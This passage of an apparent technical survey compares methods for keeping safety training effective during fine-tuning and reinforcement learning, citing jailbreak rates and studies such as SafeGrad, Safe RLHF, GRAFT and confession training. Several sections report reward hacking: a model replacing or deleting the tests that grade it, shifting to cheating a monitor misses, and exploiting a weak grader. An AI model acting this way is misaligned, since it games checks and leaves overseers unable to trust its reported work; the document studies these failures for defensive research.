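A remedy for crowding out is worth using only if other data weakens the safety signal. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, either alone or mixed with 12,000 general instructions. The table shows how many jailbreaks from a separate test, WildJailbreak, succeeded afterwards, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

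| Training | Qwen2.5: jailbreaks | Qwen2.5: MMLU | Llama 3.1: jailbreaks | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Mistral: jailbreaks | Mistral: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 70.4 | 18.3% | 54.5 | 56.7% | 56.8 |
| Safety data alone | 0.1% | 67.2 | 0.1% | 9.3 | 0.0% | 6.3 |
| Safety and general data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 15.3% | 63.4 | 29.4% | 55.5 |

Llama and Mistral often refused harmless requests after training on safety data alone, which probably explains their collapse on MMLU. We can therefore learn little from their near-zero jailbreak rates. Qwen2.5 kept most of its knowledge, so the rise in its jailbreak rate from 0.1% to 16.3% when general data was added is good evidence that this data crowded out some of the safety training. The size of the loss depends on the test, though. On two other sets of jailbreaks, the rate rose by only about two percentage points.

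### Giving the safety signal more weight

One remedy for a signal that is rare or has small gradients is to multiply its loss or repeat its examples, but Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of such weighting can wear off during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on networks trained without regularisation. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures, about as often as networks that differed only in their random initialisation (78%).

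A classifier with one input shows why. Suppose one class sits at x = 1 and the other at x = −1, with weights v₁ and v₂, and the score is ax + b. Once both margins are large, the loss on each class is close to its weight times e^(−margin), and the two classes' pulls on b balance when

b = ½ log(v₁/v₂).

The boundary between the classes is at x = −b/a. With a weight ratio of 256, b is about 2.8. If a is 5, the boundary is more than halfway from the midpoint to the lighter class, but if a is 50, it is only about 6% of the way. Training keeps increasing a, because larger scores always lower the loss a little, while b stays the same. Weight decay limits a and dropout doesn't, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that weight decay restored some of the weighting's effect and dropout didn't.

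Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading in terms of margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is limited in length, weights can still affect performance on new data, through the margin and the match between the training and target data. The original finding is less worrying for language models because a network has to fit its training data perfectly before the effect of the weights disappears. A language model can't do that in pretraining, since the same words can continue in many ways. Even when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on a small dataset, the strongest weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect, and developers usually stop after three or four.

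Another of their results, more relevant to safety data, is that removing most of the photographs of one class made the network favour the other class. Giving the remaining photographs of that class extra weight didn't correct this. So a hundred safety examples with a weight of 100 are no substitute for 10,000 different ones. But more safety data doesn't always help. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, raising its share from 10% to 30% often made models less safe.

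### Removing conflict between gradients

Giving the safety objective extra weight is a crude answer to gradient conflict because it leaves the harmful part of the task gradient in place. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes that part. At each step, it computes one gradient on the user's task and another on a batch of safety examples. When the two point in opposing directions, it applies PCGrad's projection only to the task gradient.

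In principle, projecting out the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient can protect safety while barely slowing the task. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1, the task gradient has length 20, and the cosine between them is −0.05. The task's side effect on safety is 20 × (−0.05) = −1, which cancels all the progress from the safety gradient. After the projection, safety makes its full progress of 1, and the task loses about 0.25% of its own progress.

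Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification. When they replaced a quarter of these with harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful answers on 53.8% of test prompts. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data lowered this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad, using the same safety examples, lowered it to 4.2%. Averaged over several shares of harmful data, task accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

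The whole difference can't be attributed to the projection. SafeGrad uses a full batch of safety examples at every step, so safety has the same nominal weight as the task, whereas simple mixing gives it about a tenth as much. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full range of probabilities on the safety prompts, instead of just a written refusal. With 20% harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 32.7% with simple mixing, 11.7% with projection and written refusals, and 4.4% with the full method. A run with equal weight and no projection would show how much the projection contributes.

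The richer target made a large difference when safety data was scarce. With ten safety examples, the rate was 31.5% with written refusals and 4.6% with the original model's probabilities. Raising the weight on safety from 0.5 to 100 had much less effect, lowering the rate only from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy by about a point. But matching the original model can only preserve safe behaviour that the original model already has. It also requires running a second copy of the model, and SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

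Projection may not help when the other data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine between the safety and task gradients of 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. If the gradients don't conflict, projection changes nothing, so it can't restore a safety signal that ordinary data crowds out by volume alone. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, which is compatible with Yi's result because individual steps can conflict often even when the average cosine is near zero. When the gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* corrects one of the two at random so that neither objective consistently takes priority.

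Other projection methods protect general ability from safety training, which is the opposite problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on small datasets of general skills and remove every component of the safety gradient that lies in the space those gradients span:

g_safe ← g_safe − U(Uᵀg_safe),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions that cover this space. They recompute U from time to time as the model changes. With supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, the average gain across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1.

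*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The method runs general text through the model and records the inputs K to each weight matrix W. It then restricts safety training to changes Δ for which ΔK is approximately zero. Since (W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK, the matrix's output on that text barely changes. The paper reports that the method produced safer models than existing methods on seven tests, with almost no loss of general ability, and needed only 40% of a public safety dataset.

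Both methods give the strong signal priority. If a general skill's gradient points along (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves (0, 0.8), and the safety objective makes 64% of the progress it would make alone. The loss is the same if the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8), even though that gradient would have helped the general skill. These methods suit a developer whose safety training damages the model's other abilities. They could further weaken a safety signal that other objectives already crowd out.

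### Raising the weight until a limit is met

A fixed weight has to be right in advance. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead adjusts the weight during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a reward model r on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model c on judgements of harm. Training then looks for the most helpful behaviour whose average cost stays below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

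L(θ, λ) = E[r − λ(c − d)],

which the language model's weights θ maximise. The multiplier λ is the current price of harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates it by gradient ascent within fixed bounds, which amounts to

λ ← λ + α(C − d), kept between 0 and λ_max,

where C is the measured average cost and α is a step size. The price rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies. *Safe RLHF* alternates between updating the model and updating λ, uses a moving average of the cost, and divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. Helpfulness then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If λ starts at 1, α is 0.1 and the cost stays 0.5 above the limit, λ reaches 3 after 40 updates, and safety's weight has risen from 50% to 75%.

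This directly counters gradient domination between rewards, because the weight keeps rising while helpfulness overwhelms safety. It doesn't help when every answer to a prompt has the same cost, because the cost advantage is then zero and multiplying it has no effect. It also handles rare violations poorly. Suppose harmful answers cost 1, harmless ones cost −1 and the limit is 0. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the average cost is −0.998, so λ falls to zero. The model could give harmful answers almost half the time before λ began to rise. A lower limit would help, but the developer would have to know how low to set it.

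Published results are mixed. Adjustable weights clearly helped in the self-driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues. Niu and colleagues used *Safe RLHF* as a comparison method on Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7.5% before training to 41.3% afterwards. Preference tuning for helpfulness alone raised it to 57.3%, while preference tuning for safety lowered it to 5.7%. The constraint in *Safe RLHF* may have limited the damage without preventing it. It allows a model that starts well below the harm limit to become more harmful until it reaches that limit. However, Niu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned *Safe RLHF* as carefully as their own.

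Much of the later work tries to reduce the memory and computation that *Safe RLHF* needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method uses a lot of both because it has to train three models. That paper and *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) add the constraint to preference tuning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that accept images.

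*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer, so the two objectives never compete in training. It also describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make rare but severe harm harder to overlook than it is in an average.

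### Training safety in its own parameters

Mou and colleagues avoid the competition by training on safety data alone, but in a small set of added weights. They use LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

In the main experiments, the product has rank 8, so it can respond to only eight directions in its input. Training this way on the same 4,000 safety examples lowered the jailbreak rate to 7.8% for Qwen2.5, 0.5% for Llama 3.1 and 7.2% for Mistral, all well below the rates from the mixture with general data. MMLU scores fell by about one point for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and by about three for Mistral.

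Mou and colleagues attribute this to geometry. They compared the main input directions of the safety update with those of the original matrix. The similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. If the two sets of directions are perpendicular, the safety update should mostly not change the model's existing computations. But the low similarity for LoRA is about what chance would produce, since two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, would nearly always have similarities below 0.1. The high similarity for ordinary fine-tuning is more informative because chance can't explain it.

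Measurements of the models' internal activations give better support. LoRA changed most weight matrices more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it shifted the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The update therefore seems to be selective, though the reason is unclear.

A developer can also add such updates as people discover new attacks. Mou and colleagues divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. Llama 3.1's rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original. The attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers would adapt. Mou and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models or reinforcement learning, where a safety signal is most likely to compete with strong task rewards.

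### When the safety signal is partly wrong

Balancing modalities carries little risk of teaching the network something false. Pictures and sound share the same correct label, so a stronger gradient for the sound still pushes toward the right answer. A safety signal, however, comes from a grader, a set of rules or human judgements, all of which are sometimes wrong, so a remedy that strengthens the signal also strengthens the effect of its errors.

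Suppose a helpful answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and a grader subtracts λ from any answer it considers harmful. Such an answer earns 1 − λ, so the model learns to refuse once λ exceeds 1, even if the request is harmless and the grader is wrong. Raising λ therefore can't enforce the grader's correct judgements without also enforcing equally confident mistakes. Over-refusal in the models that Mou and colleagues trained on safety data alone is an extreme case of this, and the LLaMA models with 2,000 refusals in their training data are a milder one.

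A model can also learn to satisfy the signal without acquiring the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Doubling the reward would only have made it run to the right more reliably. Similarly, a stronger honesty reward could make a model like the late o3 checkpoint look more honest when it expects to be graded on honesty, but change little otherwise.

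*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when developers penalise only the cheating they can detect. The team trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that require reaching a target using each given number once. The model returned both its solution and the test that graded it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check on which numbers it used, or by changing the puzzle to an easier one. An automatic monitor caught only the replaced tests.

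Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of its answers and deleted the check in 1.6%. When training penalized every answer the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted the check in about 26% of answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Different penalties gave similar results. The penalty removed the incentive for cheating that the monitor could detect, but cheating it missed still earned full reward, so training selected for cheating it missed.

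### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which uses the same monitor to control which weights each answer updates, without changing the reward. The method freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to each layer. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, and all other answers update both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

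GRAFT doubles the gradient from flagged answers on the forget adapter to keep the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. These answers update only half as many weights, so without the doubling the model would learn detectable cheating more slowly than other behaviour. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which would cancel much of this adjustment, so GRAFT estimates that size from the gradients before routing. GRAFT also spends part of training on ordinary programming problems with only the retain adapter switched on, because the final model has to work without the forget adapter.

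In the arithmetic experiment, the full model learned to cheat by replacing tests in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the cheating rate to 1.6%. The resulting model solved 79% of the puzzles in a version that made cheating impossible, well above its score before training. When every answer updated both adapters, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

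It is less obvious why GRAFT also prevents the cheating that the monitor misses. In this experiment, the full model was already earning its reward by replacing tests, so training put little pressure on it to find other tricks. Ward and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that amounts to deliberate gradient starvation. If the forget adapter already makes an undetected cheat likely, the retain adapter has little error left to learn from. Features in the forget adapter may also absorb most of the update. The researchers consider their evidence for the last two explanations limited.

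Discovery can't be the full explanation, because GRAFT also worked on a fixed set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of programming agents, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating transcripts. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, too low to tell them apart. The researchers did only one training run per method.

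Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress that their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* used only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks that took a single answer. The monitors were fixed rules with simple blind spots, whereas a developer would probably use a language model, whose mistakes are harder to predict. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected cheating, so their results don't show how common that problem is.

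GRAFT can also fail. Unflagged answers train both adapters, so some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. If the full model cheats every time, there are no honest answers to learn from, and in one small environment of this kind a penalty taught the task slightly better than GRAFT did. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT and needed no monitor during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing earlier, during pretraining, to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that developers can switch off.

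### Rewarding honest reports separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty that doesn't compete with the task reward. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

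Under a combined reward, a deceptive answer that gains 1 point for apparent success and loses 0.1 for dishonesty still earns a net 0.9. With separate rewards, the model keeps its point for the answer and earns more by admitting the deception. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

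OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, invent facts or break instructions. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in half of them, about 9% of its misbehaviour would have gone unreported. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

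The most relevant experiment used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which got worse according to a stronger grader. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the grader. This suggests that a faulty safety signal does less harm when honesty is the easiest way to earn reward. The explanation may not hold for a more capable model that can easily invent convincing stories.

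Confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation. If developers lowered the reward for an answer because of what the model confessed, the model would again have a reason to hide its cheating. Both rewards also change the same weights, so separating them doesn't rule out gradient conflict.

### The remedies compared

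Some remedies from other areas remain untested on safety signals. Gradient modulation slows learning from a dominant modality, and it could similarly slow learning from an easy cue in safety data. If the model lacks capacity, the natural remedy is a larger one, but the supporting experiments used facts, simple skills and translation. Some evidence supports GDPO-style normalisation and a separate stage for safety data, though the evidence for GDPO comes mostly from tasks other than refusing harmful requests.

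| Remedy | Cause addressed | Evidence on safety signals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weights or repeated examples | Rare signals, small gradients | With projection, 200 times the weight cut harmful answers from 4.4% to 3.4% | Lower task accuracy, stronger errors |
| Slowing the leading signal | Gradient starvation | Untested | Slower learning of the main task |
| Larger model | Capacity competition | Untested | More computation |
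| Normalising rewards separately | One reward setting the scale for all | Slightly safer driving; untested on harmful requests | Nearly satisfied rewards can hold back harder ones |
| Projecting the task gradient | Gradient conflict | 4.2% harmful answers, against 37.5% with simple mixing | Up to four times the GPU memory and time |
| Projecting the safety gradient | Safety training that damages other skills | Average gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen2.5 | Weaker safety updates |
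| Adjustable multiplier | Gradient domination between rewards | Safer driving; mixed results on harmful requests | An extra cost model, and average limits that can miss rare harm |
| Separate low-rank weights | Competition with general data | 7.8% successful jailbreaks in Qwen2.5, against 16.3% with mixed data | Small losses of general ability; untested in reinforcement learning |
| Separate stage for safety data | Any competition within one run | Gains last or fade depending on later data | Risk of overwriting |
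| GRAFT | Rewards that favour cheating | 1.6% cheating, against about 26% with a penalty | Needs a monitor and may delete useful skills |
| Confession training | Honesty competing with task reward | 4.4% of cases with unreported misbehaviour | An extra output and grader; doesn't prevent misbehaviour |
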